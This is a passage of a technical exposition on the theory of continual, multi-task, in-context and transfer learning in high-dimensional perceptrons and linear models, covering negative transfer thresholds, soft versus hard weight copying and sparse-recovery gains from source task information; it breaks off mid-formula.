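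## Learning several tasks in sequence or together

A Bayes-optimal learner that knows how two tasks are related never does worse on the second task by using data from the first. Practical training methods usually have to assume a relation, and a wrong assumption can worsen performance on the second task.

*Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a binary perceptron that learns from two teachers in turn. The student first trains on α₁ examples per weight from one teacher, then on α₂ examples per weight from a second, without access to the first examples. The similarity between the two teachers is ρ.

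Some forgetting is unavoidable because one student cannot match two different teachers. The right value for a weight helps on both tasks if the teachers agree on it, but otherwise a gain on one task is a loss on the other. The student's overlaps with the two teachers therefore satisfy R₁ + R₂ ≤ 1 + ρ. At ρ = 0.5, a student that learns the second task perfectly has an error of 33% on the first, and the lowest error it can reach equally on both tasks is 23%.

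### Training probabilities instead of weights

Gradient descent cannot change a binary weight in small steps, so Li and colleagues train the probability that each weight is +1. The average ŵᵢ of weight i then lies between −1 and +1, and its variance is 1 − ŵᵢ². In a large network, the weighted sum of a student drawn from these probabilities is approximately Gaussian. The probability that this student classifies example μ correctly is Φ(u_μ), with

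u_μ = y_μ Σᵢ ŵᵢ x_μi / √(Σᵢ (1 − ŵᵢ²)).

Training on the first task minimises L₁ = −Σ_μ ln Φ(u_μ). The binary student that makes the predictions takes the sign of each ŵᵢ. On the second task, the loss has an extra term:

L₂ = −Σ_μ ln Φ(u_μ) + γ Σᵢ KL(ŵᵢ ‖ ŵᵢ⁽¹⁾).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probability for a weight is from the one learned from the first task. With γ = 1, the probability learned from the first task acts as the prior for the second.

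Training on probabilities changes the learning curve even for a single task. The error falls continuously and reaches zero near α = 1.7, instead of jumping to zero at α ≈ 1.249. Gradient descent also took longest to converge at a sample ratio near 1.7, in runs with 3,000 weights averaged over 20 trials. The replica calculation agrees only roughly. At the low but positive temperature used, the error falls below 1% beyond α = 1.7 but does not reach zero. Li and colleagues conjecture that it does reach zero at temperature zero.

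The curve is probably smooth because the binary student made from the signs does not have to fit every example during training, so it can pass through the empty region around the teacher.

Li and colleagues count the absence of a metastable state as an advantage for training. However, it does not reduce the number of examples needed, since approximate message passing already generalises perfectly from 1.493 examples per weight. They also tried starting the first task from a uniform prior, as Bayes' rule would require, and the student then needed even more examples.

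### The Franz–Parisi potential

Predicting the learning curve for the second task requires treating the result of the first as fixed. The Franz–Parisi potential, which comes from the theory of disordered magnets, does this in two stages, as *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) explains. The first stage picks a reference configuration at random from the equilibrium distribution of one system. The second calculates the free energy of another system held at a given distance from that reference.

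If both systems consist of students that fit the same examples, the potential gives the typical number of fitting students at each distance from a typical fitting student. *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses* (2014) used it this way to explain why binary weights that fit a training set are hard to find.

In the version for two tasks, the reference is the result of the first task, and the KL term replaces the fixed distance. The potential is

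(1/d) E ⟨ln ∫ exp(−βL₂(ŵ)) dŵ⟩₁,

where ⟨·⟩₁ averages over first-task results, each with probability proportional to exp(−βL₁), and E averages over teachers and training sets. The logarithm is inside the average over first-task results, so the second task's examples cannot influence the first result. With both integrals inside the logarithm, the formula would describe training on the two tasks at once.

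The replica calculation uses two groups of copies of the network. The first group learns the first task, and one of its copies serves as the reference for every copy in the second group. As the number of copies in each group goes to zero, the second group stops affecting the first. The single-task equations therefore give the overlaps for the first task, which enter the equations for the second task as known values.

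Li and colleagues compared the predictions with the results of gradient descent in networks of 1,000 weights, averaged over 20 trials. They set α₁ = 2, which is enough to learn the first task. The second task needed fewer examples when the similarity between the tasks was positive, and more when it was negative. Theory and training agreed except near the transition, where training may have needed more time. The two also agreed closely in networks of 5,000 weights, over five trials, at similarities of 0.5 and 0.6.

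Reducing γ to 0.1 let the student learn the second task from fewer examples, but also made it forget much more of the first. Setting γ to 0.1 is equivalent to counting every second-task example ten times, because dividing the whole loss by γ does not move its minimum.

The KL term also limits temporary forgetting. In a run with ρ = 0.5, Li and colleagues tracked only the weights on which the two teachers agree. The correct values of these weights did not change at the switch, but the student's overlap with them dropped before later recovering. Without the KL term, the drop was sharper and the recovery faster.

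The same training principle works in networks with several layers of binary weights. When trained on standard image sets one after another, these networks forgot less than networks trained with an earlier method for binary weights. Li and colleagues caution that their finding of no first-order transition holds only for shallow networks.

### Why negative similarity hurts this student

Using the first task's result unchanged as the prior for the second is correct only if both tasks have the same teacher. If the first task leaves a 99.5% probability that a weight is +1, changing this to 99.5% for −1 adds 5.2 nats to the KL term. A prior that accounted for a similarity of ρ = 0.5 would start the second task with a probability of about 75% for +1, and moving to 99.5% for −1 would then add only 1.3 nats. For ρ = −0.5, the starting probability of +1 would be about 25%.

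The harm from negative similarity therefore comes from the assumed prior. A learner that knows ρ is negative can reverse the sign of every ŵᵢ, and one that doesn't know the sign can infer it from examples. The first teacher's weights misclassify 67% of the second task's inputs at ρ = −0.5 and 33% at ρ = 0.5. About 100 examples are enough to tell these two cases apart, however many weights the network has.

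### Training several perceptrons together

When the examples for all the tasks are available at once, a common approach is to train one student per task and penalise differences between the students. Alrashdi, Dhifallah and Sifaou (2026), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Multi–Task Learning*, analyse T perceptrons whose teachers share a common component, so that each pair of teachers has similarity ρ. Training minimises the sum of the students' losses plus

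(a/2) Σ_t |w_t|² + (b/2) Σ_t |w_t − w̄|²,

where w_t is the weight vector of student t and w̄ is the average over all students. The first term is the usual penalty on large weights. The second ties the students together, and b = 0 gives separate training. The analysis gives the exact test error in large networks for convex losses and Gaussian inputs.

When there are many tasks, joint training has the same error as separate training with two terms added to each student's loss: a further penalty on large weights, (b/2)|w|², and a reward for alignment with the teacher, −(bR/2)(v·w)². Here v is the unit vector along the part of the teacher that the student can see, and R rises from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical ones. No learner could use this modified loss directly, since v is unknown, but it explains why joint training helps. Averaging many students cancels their separate errors,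 so w̄ points along the component that the teachers share. In the examples that Alrashdi and colleagues plot, the error falls steadily as tasks are added and is almost at its limit by about 80 tasks.

Joint training also moves the error peak of double descent. With squared error and separate training, the peak is at one example per weight. As b grows, it moves towards 1/T examples per weight in each task, because tightly tied students behave like a single student with T times as much data. Alrashdi and colleagues plot the error against weights per example, so on their axis the peak moves from 1 towards T, and they describe it as postponed.

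In an example with logistic loss and two tasks, the peak for separate training is at about 2.4 examples per weight. Tying the tasks together weakly shrinks the peak, and tying them strongly brings it back at about 1.2 examples per weight.

Joint training can also give a higher error than separate training, as it did in an example with four tasks and b = 1 when the similarity was small. For many unrelated tasks, the tie only penalises large weights, and may do so more strongly than the data justify. A learner that tuned b to the similarity could avoid the extra error by setting b to zero.

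### Related tasks with few or no labels

Related tasks can lower a weak-recovery threshold when labels are missing. *Asymptotic Bayes risk of semi-supervised multitask learning on Gaussian mixture* (Nguyen and Couillet, 2023) studies tasks whose data form two Gaussian clouds. The clouds of task t are centred at +c_t and −c_t, where c_t is a hidden unit vector, and the noise has variance 1/λ in every dimension. The learner must decide which cloud a new point belongs to. The similarity ρ of two tasks is the inner product of their hidden vectors.

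If the points are labelled, a learner can multiply each point by its label and average the results. This beats guessing at any positive α, as it does under the sign rule. Without labels, the two clouds of points cancel in the average, and no learner can beat guessing on a single task until the number of points per dimension exceeds 1/λ².

Expanding Nguyen and Couillet's equations around zero overlap gives the threshold for T unlabelled tasks of equal size and noise, with similarity ρ between each pair:

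α_c = 1 / (λ² [1 + (T − 1)ρ²]).

The table shows how many points each task needs, as a share of the number that a single task would need alone.

| Similarity ρ | 2 tasks | 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 61% | 15% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |

The total number of points still grows with the number of tasks unless ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.5, learning ten tasks together takes about three times as many points as learning one task alone. Joint learning is therefore worthwhile mainly when data for the other tasks already exist.

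Tasks with non-zero similarity become learnable together. Suppose two tasks have similarity ρ = 0.7 and one data point per dimension each, and the first task has λ = 0.9. If the second task's λ is below 1, neither task is learnable alone, but both are learnable together once the second task's λ exceeds about 0.70.

The threshold disappears once a fixed share of the points, however small, has labels. Nguyen and Couillet also calculated how much a fully labelled source task helps a target task when the similarity between them is ρ = 0.8. The source helped most when the target had few labels, more noise than the source, and a signal strength near its own threshold. When the similarity is weak, the source reduces the error only by an amount of order ρ².

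The sign of the similarity does not matter here either, since switching the labels in one task reverses the sign. If every point has a label, the optimal method takes a weighted sum of the tasks' averages. For two tasks with negative similarity, the other task's average gets a negative weight. If every task has a fixed share of labelled points, the learner can estimate the similarities accurately from the data, so it does not have to assume them. The derivation assumes replica symmetry and is not a full proof.

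### A critical number of tasks

A network that trains on many tasks to handle new ones can also have a critical number of training tasks. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) study a network that receives example input-output pairs from an unfamiliar task and has to predict the output for one more input without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning, and large language models do it when a prompt contains a few worked examples.

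The network is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the attention layers in language models. Each task is a linear rule with its own random teacher of d weights. Apart from a minor term, the layer's prediction is

ŷ = Σᵢⱼ Γᵢⱼ xᵢ sⱼ,

where x is the new input and s is the average of the example inputs, each multiplied by its output. The vector s is a rough estimate of the teacher, and training determines the matrix Γ. The layer is therefore a linear perceptron with about d² weights, and it needs a number of training sequences proportional to d².

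Let T now be the number of different teachers in the training data. Lu and colleagues compare the squared error on new tasks with the error on the training tasks, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. For long sequences, plentiful training data and noiseless outputs, the difference is

1 − T/d for T < d, and 0 for T > d.

The transition is continuous, with a kink at T = d. When T < d, the training teachers span only T of the d dimensions, and on average a fraction 1 − T/d of a new teacher's squared length lies outside that span. The layer has no training data about those directions. With shorter sequences, the kink becomes a smooth bend, and the difference eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

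A learner that is Bayes-optimal for the training tasks does worse on new ones. Its prior includes only the T training teachers, and it infers which of them probably produced the examples. T must therefore grow exponentially with d before the learner does well on new tasks. The linear layer, which cannot represent this strategy, needs only on the order of d tasks.

Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations with 100 to 140 dimensions agree with it, and Lu and colleagues report similar behaviour in full nonlinear transformers.

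The critical number is lower if the tasks have a common structure. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) confines all the training teachers to the same r dimensions and uses the replica method to show that the transition then occurs at T = r. When T exceeds r, the layer does as well on new teachers from those dimensions as on the training teachers, in the limit of long training sequences.

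This specialisation has a drawback. When T exceeds r, their formulas give the following squared errors for noiseless tasks, abundant training data and a prompt with four examples per dimension.

| Dimensions shared by the training tasks | Error on new tasks within them | Error on tasks from all d dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Half of d | 0.125 | 0.63 |
| A tenth of d | 0.025 | 0.93 |

Takanami and colleagues also trained a single layer of standard, nonlinear attention with 20 input dimensions. It too benefited from the common structure, but they saw no sharp transition. They suggest that the predicted effects would be clearest with longer sequences.

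Adding training tasks does not always help. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) let the teachers vary more in some directions than in others, with patterns that can differ between training and testing. The error on test tasks falls as the number of training tasks grows if the patterns match well, but if they match badly, it can fall and then rise, or rise throughout. In some cases, though, training on a different distribution of tasks gives a lower test error than a perfect match does.

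## Transferring source weights: when it helps and when it harms

People often transfer knowledge between networks by reusing trained weights, without modelling how the tasks are related. In *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) calculated when this lowers the target error and when it causes negative transfer. In their model, the two tasks have the same output function φ, independent Gaussian inputs, and teachers v and w\* with similarity ρ. The source has α_s examples per weight and the target has α_t.

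### Copying weights or pulling towards them

Both of their methods begin by training a student on the source task alone. Training minimises

Σ_μ ℓ(y_μ, w·x_μ/√d) + (λ/2)|w|²,

where ℓ is a convex loss and λ ≥ 0 is the strength of the usual penalty on large weights. Call the resulting weights v̂.

Hard transfer copies each weight of v̂ into the target student with probability δ and keeps it fixed. Training on the target examples then determines the remaining weights. With δ = 0 this is ordinary training, and with δ = 1 the student is v̂, so the target examples have no effect. Copying also reduces the computation needed for training, because fewer weights remain to be fitted.

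Soft transfer trains every weight but adds the penalty

½ Σᵢ bᵢ (wᵢ − v̂ᵢ)²,

where bᵢ sets the strength of the pull on weight i towards its source value. Hard transfer is the extreme case in which a random fraction δ of the bᵢ are infinite and the rest are zero.

### What the theorem reduces the problem to

In a large network, the target student's error depends only on a, the component of its weights along the target teacher, and s, the length of the perpendicular part. The overlap is R = a/√(a² + s²), and under the sign rule the error is arccos(R)/π, as before.

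Dhifallah and Lu prove that two small optimisation problems, solved one after the other, give these numbers. The first finds the source student's components from α_s, λ and the loss. The second combines them with α_t, ρ and the distribution of the bᵢ to find a and s for the target student. The loss enters both problems only through its Moreau envelope,

M(t; τ) = min over c of [ℓ(y, c) + (c − t)²/(2τ)].

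Roughly, t is the student's weighted sum for an example it has not trained on, and c is the sum after it trains on that example. Training changes the sum from t to the value c that best balances a lower loss against the penalty for the change.

The theorem holds for many convex losses when λ is positive. When λ = 0, the journal version requires α_t > 1 and a strongly convex loss, which excludes unpenalised logistic regression.

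### The min-max comparison

The proof uses the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which replaces a hard random optimisation problem with an easier one that has the same solution in the limit. Any convex loss can take the form of a maximum over an extra variable, so the first step introduces one such variable u_μ for each example. The second step splits each input into a part along w\*, which determines the label, and a perpendicular part, which is independent of the label. Training then becomes the problem

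min over w, max over u of uᵀGw + ψ(w, u).

The n × d table G contains independent Gaussian numbers from the perpendicular parts, and ψ contains everything else. The easier problem replaces the table with two random vectors, g and h:

min over w, max over u of |u| g·w + |w| h·u + ψ(w, u).

With 2,500 weights and 5,000 examples, G has 12.5 million random entries, while g and h have 7,500 between them. Let F be the optimal value of the original problem and F′ that of the easier one. For any number χ and any ζ > 0,

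P(|F − χ| > ζ) ≤ 2 P(|F′ − χ| > ζ).

If F′ converges to χ as the network grows, then F must too. The second problem is easier because, once a and s are fixed, one can solve for the best direction of w, and the remaining sums converge to averages.

This gives the optimal value, but the generalisation error depends on the student that achieves it. The proof therefore repeats the comparison using only students whose a and s differ from the predicted values. The best value among these students is strictly worse, so the trained student's a and s must be close to the predicted values.

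*Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons* traces the theorem to an inequality that Gordon published in 1988, which Stojnic extended in 2013 and Thrampoulidis and colleagues developed further in 2015. The method is rigorous, whereas the replica method is heuristic because it introduces copies of the student and lets their number go to zero. But the theorem requires Gaussian inputs, and without convexity it gives only a one-sided bound. It therefore does not give exact results for students restricted to binary weights, which do not form a convex set.

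### When copying beats training

The squared loss with λ = 0 and both sample ratios above 1 has a solution in closed form. Suppose that the student outputs its weighted sum, while the teacher outputs φ(z) for a weighted sum z. Define

c = E[zφ(z)] and σ² = E[φ(z)²] − c².

To a linear student, the teacher's output looks like cz plus noise of variance σ². Least squares finds the weights cw\* plus an estimation error, as in the noisy linear perceptron. Training on the target alone therefore adds σ²/(α_t − 1) to the unavoidable error σ². Using the source student unchanged adds

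D = 2c²(1 − ρ) + σ²/(α_s − 1).

The first term comes from the distance between the two teachers, and the second from the source student's own estimation error. Copying every weight is better when D is below σ²/(α_t − 1), which gives the threshold of Dhifallah and Lu:

ρ > ρ_c = 1 − C[1/(α_t − 1) − 1/(α_s − 1)], with C = σ²/(2c²).

If the student copies only a fraction δ of the weights, their errors act as extra noise of variance δD while it fits the other weights. The target error is

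E(δ) = α_t(σ² + δD)/(α_t + δ − 1).

This function either always rises or always falls as δ goes from 0 to 1. The best δ is therefore 0 below the threshold ρ_c and 1 above it.

For the rule max(0, z), known as ReLU, c = 1/2 and σ² = 1/4, so C = 1/2. With α_t = 2 and α_s = 4, the threshold is ρ_c ≈ 0.67. The formula gives the following squared errors.

| Similarity ρ | No weights copied | Half copied | All copied |
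|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The threshold ρ_c rises with the amount of target data and falls with the amount of source data. If the target has more examples than the source, ρ_c exceeds 1 and copying the source weights always increases the error.

### How much target data makes copying harmful

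Solving the condition for α_t shows that copying helps only while

α_t < 1 + 1/[(1 − ρ)/C + 1/(α_s − 1)].

With unlimited source data, the limit becomes 1 + C/(1 − ρ). For the ReLU rule and ρ = 0.9, it is 6 examples per weight.

| Similarity ρ | Limit on α_t with α_s = 10 | Limit on α_t with unlimited source data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 8.6 | 51 |

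Dhifallah and Lu explain the transition by treating the mismatch between the teachers as noise in the source labels, which extra source data can overcome if ρ is large. But more source data only brings the source student closer to cv, which remains a fixed distance from cw\*, so it does not average out the mismatch. Once the target has enough examples, its own estimation error is smaller than that distance.

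Transfer never helps a noiseless linear target when α_t is above 1. Here φ(z) = z, so c = 1, σ² = 0 and C = 0, which gives a threshold of ρ_c = 1. Without noise, least squares recovers the teacher's weights exactly, so copying weights from any other teacher would fix some of them at wrong values.

Noise of variance σ² in the linear output gives C = σ²/2. If σ² = 1, the limits are the same as for ReLU, whose output acts, for a linear student, as a signal plus equally strong noise. If σ² = 0.1, a source with ρ = 0.9 and unlimited data helps only when α_t is below 1.5.

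### The effect of a better baseline

The threshold compares copying with least squares, whose error has its double-descent peak at α_t = 1. Almost any fixed weights do better than least squares near this peak, so copied weights can lower the error there without being good. For the ReLU rule with unlimited source data, ρ_c is below −1 when α_t is less than 1.25, which means that copying lowers the error even if every source weight has the wrong sign. Even at α_t = 2, the error of 0.50 in the table is no better than always predicting zero.

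Regularisation improves target-only training, so copying source weights helps in fewer cases. Ridge regression adds the penalty (λ/2)|w|² to the squared loss. At α_t = 2, the best value, λ = 1, lowers the target-only error from 0.50 to 0.35. If the source student with α_s = 4 also uses its best penalty, copying all the weights gives a lower error only when ρ exceeds about 0.88, rather than 0.67 without regularisation. For ρ = 0.9 and unlimited source data, copying helps only up to α_t = 4.8, rather than 6. The closed-form threshold therefore shows how each factor matters, but it overstates how often copying is worthwhile when the penalty is tuned.

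### Classification by sign

Under the sign rule, the length of the weight vector does not affect the answers, so the regression threshold does not apply. For the squared loss without regularisation, the preprint by Dhifallah and Lu proves that some amount of copying helps if

ρ > 1 − (1 − 2/π) α_t (α_s − α_t) / [(α_s − 1)(α_t − 1)(4α_t/π + 2 − 4/π)].

With α_t = 2 and α_s = 4, the right-hand side is about 0.85. The condition holds when copying a very small fraction of the weights lowers the error, in which case some positive δ beats ordinary training. Dhifallah and Lu do not prove that the condition is necessary, since the error could first rise with δ and then fall below its starting value. But in their simulations, the condition gave the correct boundary for most parameter settings.

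Their error formula also shows that the best δ can change gradually under the sign rule instead of jumping. At these sample ratios, it rises from 0 at ρ ≈ 0.85 to 1 at ρ ≈ 0.89. The benefit in this range is tiny, since copying half the weights at ρ = 0.87 lowers the error only from 20.6% to 20.4%. The choice matters more further from the threshold, where copying all the weights gives an error of 16.4% at ρ = 0.95 and 23.8% at ρ = 0.8.

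A source with ρ = 0.8 would still help a Bayes-optimal learner, as in the earlier calculations. The harm comes from copying weights unchanged, including the ones that are wrong for the target.

The journal version replaces the closed formula with a test that also covers other losses and positive values of λ. The test solves three linear equations to calculate how a and s begin to change as δ increases from zero. Dhifallah and Lu found that it predicted the boundary well for both the squared loss and the least absolute deviation loss, |1 − yz|, where z is now the student's weighted sum.

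### Simulations of hard and soft transfer

The main simulations, which used 2,500 weights and averaged 100 trials, agreed closely with the theory. In one, the students learned sign labels by logistic regression with ρ = 0.85, λ = 0.3 and ten times as many source examples as target examples. Copying half the weights helped when α_t was small but did harm when it was larger. Soft transfer generally had a lower error than hard transfer.

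Four further simulations tested whether the transition persists with some regularisation, λ = 0.1.

| Task | Loss | α_t | α_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU regression | Squared | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| ReLU regression | Squared | 2 | 4 |
| Sign classification | Squared | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Sign classification | Hinge | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The best δ jumped from 0 to 1 in all four cases, including the one with fewer target examples than weights, which the closed formula does not cover. For sign classification, switching from squared loss to hinge loss barely moved the boundary.

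Dhifallah and Lu compared the two methods using the ReLU rule, 1,000 weights and 50 trials. With ρ = 0.75 and twelve times as many source examples as target examples, soft transfer had the lowest error at every α_t. As before, copying half the weights helped only at small α_t. They then varied ρ, holding α_t at 1.5 and α_s at 12. Ordinary training was best when ρ was very small, soft transfer was best at moderate values, and copying every weight was best when ρ was close to 1.

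Soft transfer can also help when the source has less data than the target. In the journal version's simulations of this case, it did slightly better than ordinary training, while hard transfer did not help.

The overall strength of the pull affected the error more than how the pull varied between weights. Drawing the square roots of the bᵢ at random from a uniform or a beta distribution, while keeping their average the same, gave only slightly higher error than equal pulls.

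### Why soft transfer is safer

A fixed pull towards the source weights can still cause harm. In *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose*, Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk (2021) compared soft transfer for linear regression, in which a single penalty pulls the target weights towards the source solution, with ridge regression on the target alone. They tuned the strength of the penalty in both methods. Soft transfer did not always win, but it did if the tasks were sufficiently related and the source solution was sufficiently accurate.

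In the simplest case, the inputs are independent and have equal variance. Soft transfer then has the same error formula as ridge regression, except that the squared distance between the source solution and the target weights replaces the squared length of the target weights. Soft transfer therefore has lower error than ridge regression exactly when the source solution is closer to the target weights than the zero vector is. If the two teachers have the same length and the source solution equals the source teacher's weights, this requires ρ > 1/2. Unlike the threshold for hard transfer, this threshold does not depend on the number of target examples.

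Dhifallah and Lu's version has both penalties, λ and b. When all the pulls are equal, the two penalties together pull the target student towards

b/(λ + b) · v̂,

a shrunken copy of the source weights. A learner that tunes both can set b to zero, so it never does worse than the best ridge regression. In the earlier ReLU example, with α_t = 2 and α_s = 4, the best penalties give an error of 0.35 at ρ = 0, 0.33 at ρ = 0.67 and 0.31 at ρ = 0.9. At each of these values it does better than either copying everything or training without a penalty. At ρ = 0.9, the best target for the pull is about two thirds of the source weights.

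This safety depends on finding good values for the penalties. The calculation treats the similarity and the noise as known. In practice, one would have to estimate them or set aside some target examples to choose the penalties.

### A choice between methods, not the start of learning

The transition at ρ_c differs in kind from those at α_c and α_IT. At α_IT, one additional example per thousand weights can change the best achievable error from 19% to zero. At ρ_c, two training methods have the same error, and the better method changes from one to the other. The best δ jumps, but the error of the better method is continuous and only its slope changes. Both methods may generalise well at that point, or both may do so badly.

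An earlier result for linear regression makes the difference clearer. Dar and Baraniuk (2020), in *Double Double Descent*, calculated when copying t of the d weights is better than training them, for any finite network with at least d + 2 target examples. When the student uses every input, the condition is

(expected squared error of the copied weights) < tσ²/(n − d − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the output noise and n is the number of target examples. The right-hand side is approximately the squared error that these weights would have after training. For large networks, random copying and teachers of length √d, dividing both sides by d gives the same threshold as Dhifallah and Lu's formula with C = σ²/2.

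The crossover is exact even in a small network, whereas the jump in the binary perceptron becomes sharp only as d goes to infinity. The crossover is therefore a phase transition in a looser sense, since it does not depend on many weights changing together.

### When weights outnumber examples

Copying weights can have less intuitive effects when there are fewer examples than weights. Dar and Baraniuk studied students with up to 120 weights, 20 target examples and 50 source examples, and averaged the results over 250 runs. Copying more weights, instead of setting them to zero, lowered the error when the tasks were closely related, made no difference for one less related pair and raised the error when the tasks were very different.

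The target error can peak in two places. One peak occurs when the number of trained target weights equals the number of target examples, as in ordinary double descent. The other occurs when the number of trained source weights equals the number of source examples, because the source solution is then very inaccurate and copying its weights transfers the errors to the target. Dar and colleagues found this second peak in soft transfer from the same kind of source solution too. The target error can therefore peak even when the target has ample data.

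A source task with larger weights than the target's can be better to copy from than an identical one. When a student with more weights than examples takes the shortest vector that fits, its weights are too small on average. With 50 source examples and 120 weights, they average 42% of their true values. Larger weights in the source teacher can partly compensate for this. If the target student copies eight of the 120 weights, Dar and Baraniuk's formula puts the best source values for those eight at about 2.2 times the target's. The source teacher's other weights should be zero, because they only add error to the copied ones. If the student copies all 120, the best source values equal the target's.

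### Later results

Dhifallah and Lu's conclusion that a source with less data never helps hard transfer assumes the same output noise in both tasks. Suppose instead that the source has noise variance σ_s² and the target has σ_t². For linear outputs and teachers of length √d, copying every weight is better than least squares on the target when

2(1 − ρ) + σ_s²/(α_s − 1) < σ_t²/(α_t − 1).

A small source with little noise can satisfy this condition. With σ_s² = 0.1, σ_t² = 1, α_s = 2 and α_t = 4, copying helps once ρ exceeds about 0.88, even though the target has twice as much data. *When to Transfer* (2025) similarly finds that adding source examples to the target's training set helps most when the target is noisy, the source has little noise and the tasks are closely aligned.

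In a two-layer network, the first layer computes features and the second combines them. In *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets*, Gerace, Saglietti and colleagues (2021) copied only the first layer and retrained the second. They too found cases of negative transfer, but their method can reuse features even when the two tasks combine them differently, which a perceptron cannot do.

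Exact results now extend beyond a single source and a quadratic penalty. In *Multi-Environment GLAMP*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) used a form of approximate message passing to calculate the errors of three methods that combine several data sets. The first pools the data, the second averages separately trained weights, and the third trains on the sources, then shrinks the target weights towards the resulting weights. All three use the Lasso, a penalty on the absolute values of the weights that sets many of them to zero.

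## Sparse tasks: transferring knowledge of which inputs matter

A source task can provide a list of the inputs that matter, as well as the values of its weights. If most inputs have no effect on the output, this list can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to learn the target task, even when the two tasks give the listed inputs quite different weights.

### The recovery transition

Here the teacher is linear, and its outputs are exact weighted sums of its inputs. A fraction κ of its weights are Gaussian and the rest are zero. Finding these weights from n = αd outputs is the central problem of compressed sensing, which reconstructs signals from few measurements, for example to shorten magnetic resonance scans.

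In principle, any α above κ is enough. Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues (2011) explain in *Statistical-physics-based reconstruction in compressed sensing* that a learner could try to solve the equations for every possible choice of κd non-zero weights. Once there are more outputs than non-zero weights, only the correct choice gives consistent equations, and solving them gives the weights. This search is impractical, since 100 weights with 10 non-zero ones already allow 1.7 × 10¹³ choices.

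The Lasso, which adds a penalty on the absolute weights to the squared error, avoids the search. With exact outputs and a very weak penalty, it picks the weight vector with the smallest sum of absolute weights among those that fit. Approximate message passing (AMP) instead uses the prior, including the value of κ. *Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing* (Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues, 2012) calculates how many examples per weight each method needs. The table gives the paper's values, except for AMP's threshold at κ = 0.1, which comes from solving its state evolution equation.

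| Fraction κ of non-zero weights | Unlimited computation | AMP | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

With 10,000 weights, of which 1,000 are non-zero, AMP needs about 2,100 outputs and the Lasso about 3,300.

Below its threshold, AMP gets stuck in a metastable state, so its error jumps, whereas the Lasso's error rises continuously from zero because the correct weights no longer have the smallest sum of absolute values. At κ = 0.4, AMP still has a lower error than the Lasso wherever AMP fails to recover the teacher.

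AMP's advantage over the Lasso depends on a good prior. If the non-zero weights are +1 or −1 but AMP uses a Gaussian prior for them, it has almost no advantage. The Lasso's threshold is the same for every symmetric distribution of the non-zero weights. The limit α = κ is less sensitive to the prior. Krzakala and colleagues show that when α is above κ, the posterior concentrates on the true weights even if the prior has the wrong κ and the wrong distribution, as long as it favours zeros.

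Krzakala and colleagues find no sharp transition once the noise variance exceeds about 0.00078, which at κ = 0.4 is only 0.2% of the output variance. With less noise, the hard phase remains.

An experimenter who can choose the inputs can close most of AMP's gap without a source task. The experimenter divides the weights into blocks, takes extra measurements of the first block and links each block to its neighbours. AMP recovers the first block, and each recovered block helps it recover the next. With 20 blocks, AMP needs only 0.13 outputs per weight at κ = 0.1 and 0.43 at κ = 0.4. The design does not help the Lasso, because the correct weights do not minimise its penalty at these sample ratios.

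### What a source list saves

If a source task supplies the correct list, the student can drop all other inputs and apply ordinary least squares to the listed ones. This leaves κd unknowns, which κd equations can determine, so α = κ is enough and no search is necessary. This works even if the similarity ρ between the two teachers is zero, because the list does not include the signs or sizes of the target weights. However, the source student must first find the list exactly, which takes 0.33 examples per weight with the Lasso at κ = 0.1.

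When the list may be incomplete, the student can leave the listed weights unpenalised and apply the Lasso penalty to the others. Let ℓ be the share of all weights on the list and u the share that are non-zero but missing from it. For Gaussian inputs and exact outputs, the threshold is

α = ℓ + min over t of [u(1 + t²) + (1 − ℓ − u) g(t)], with g(t) = E[max(|G| − t, 0)²],

where G is standard Gaussian. Without a list, ℓ = 0 and u = κ, and this becomes the Lasso equation in the 2012 paper. For κ = 0.1 it gives the middle column below. The last column lets the student also choose the best penalty for the listed weights.

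| Source list | α needed, listed weights unpenalised | α needed, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and clean | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Misses a tenth of the non-zero weights | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Misses half of them | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Complete, plus as many irrelevant inputs | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| As long as the correct list, but all irrelevant | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| No list | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Each irrelevant input on an unpenalised list requires one extra example. When a tenth of the nonzero weights are missing from the list, each missing weight requires about six examples, because the student has to find it among many zeros. A list that is somewhat too long is therefore better than one that is too short. A completely wrong list causes negative transfer if the student treats its inputs as relevant, but if the list is known to be wrong, excluding those inputs improves performance slightly.

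### Passing on values or a list

Okajima and Obuchi (2024), in *Transfer Learning in ℓ1 Regularized Regression*, used the replica method to compare the two kinds of source information. Their procedure first applies the Lasso to the source and target data together, which gives weights v̂. It then uses the target data alone to find a correction w that minimises

½ Σ_μ (y_μ − (c v̂ + w)·x_μ/√d)² + Σᵢ (λ + Δᵢ)|wᵢ|.

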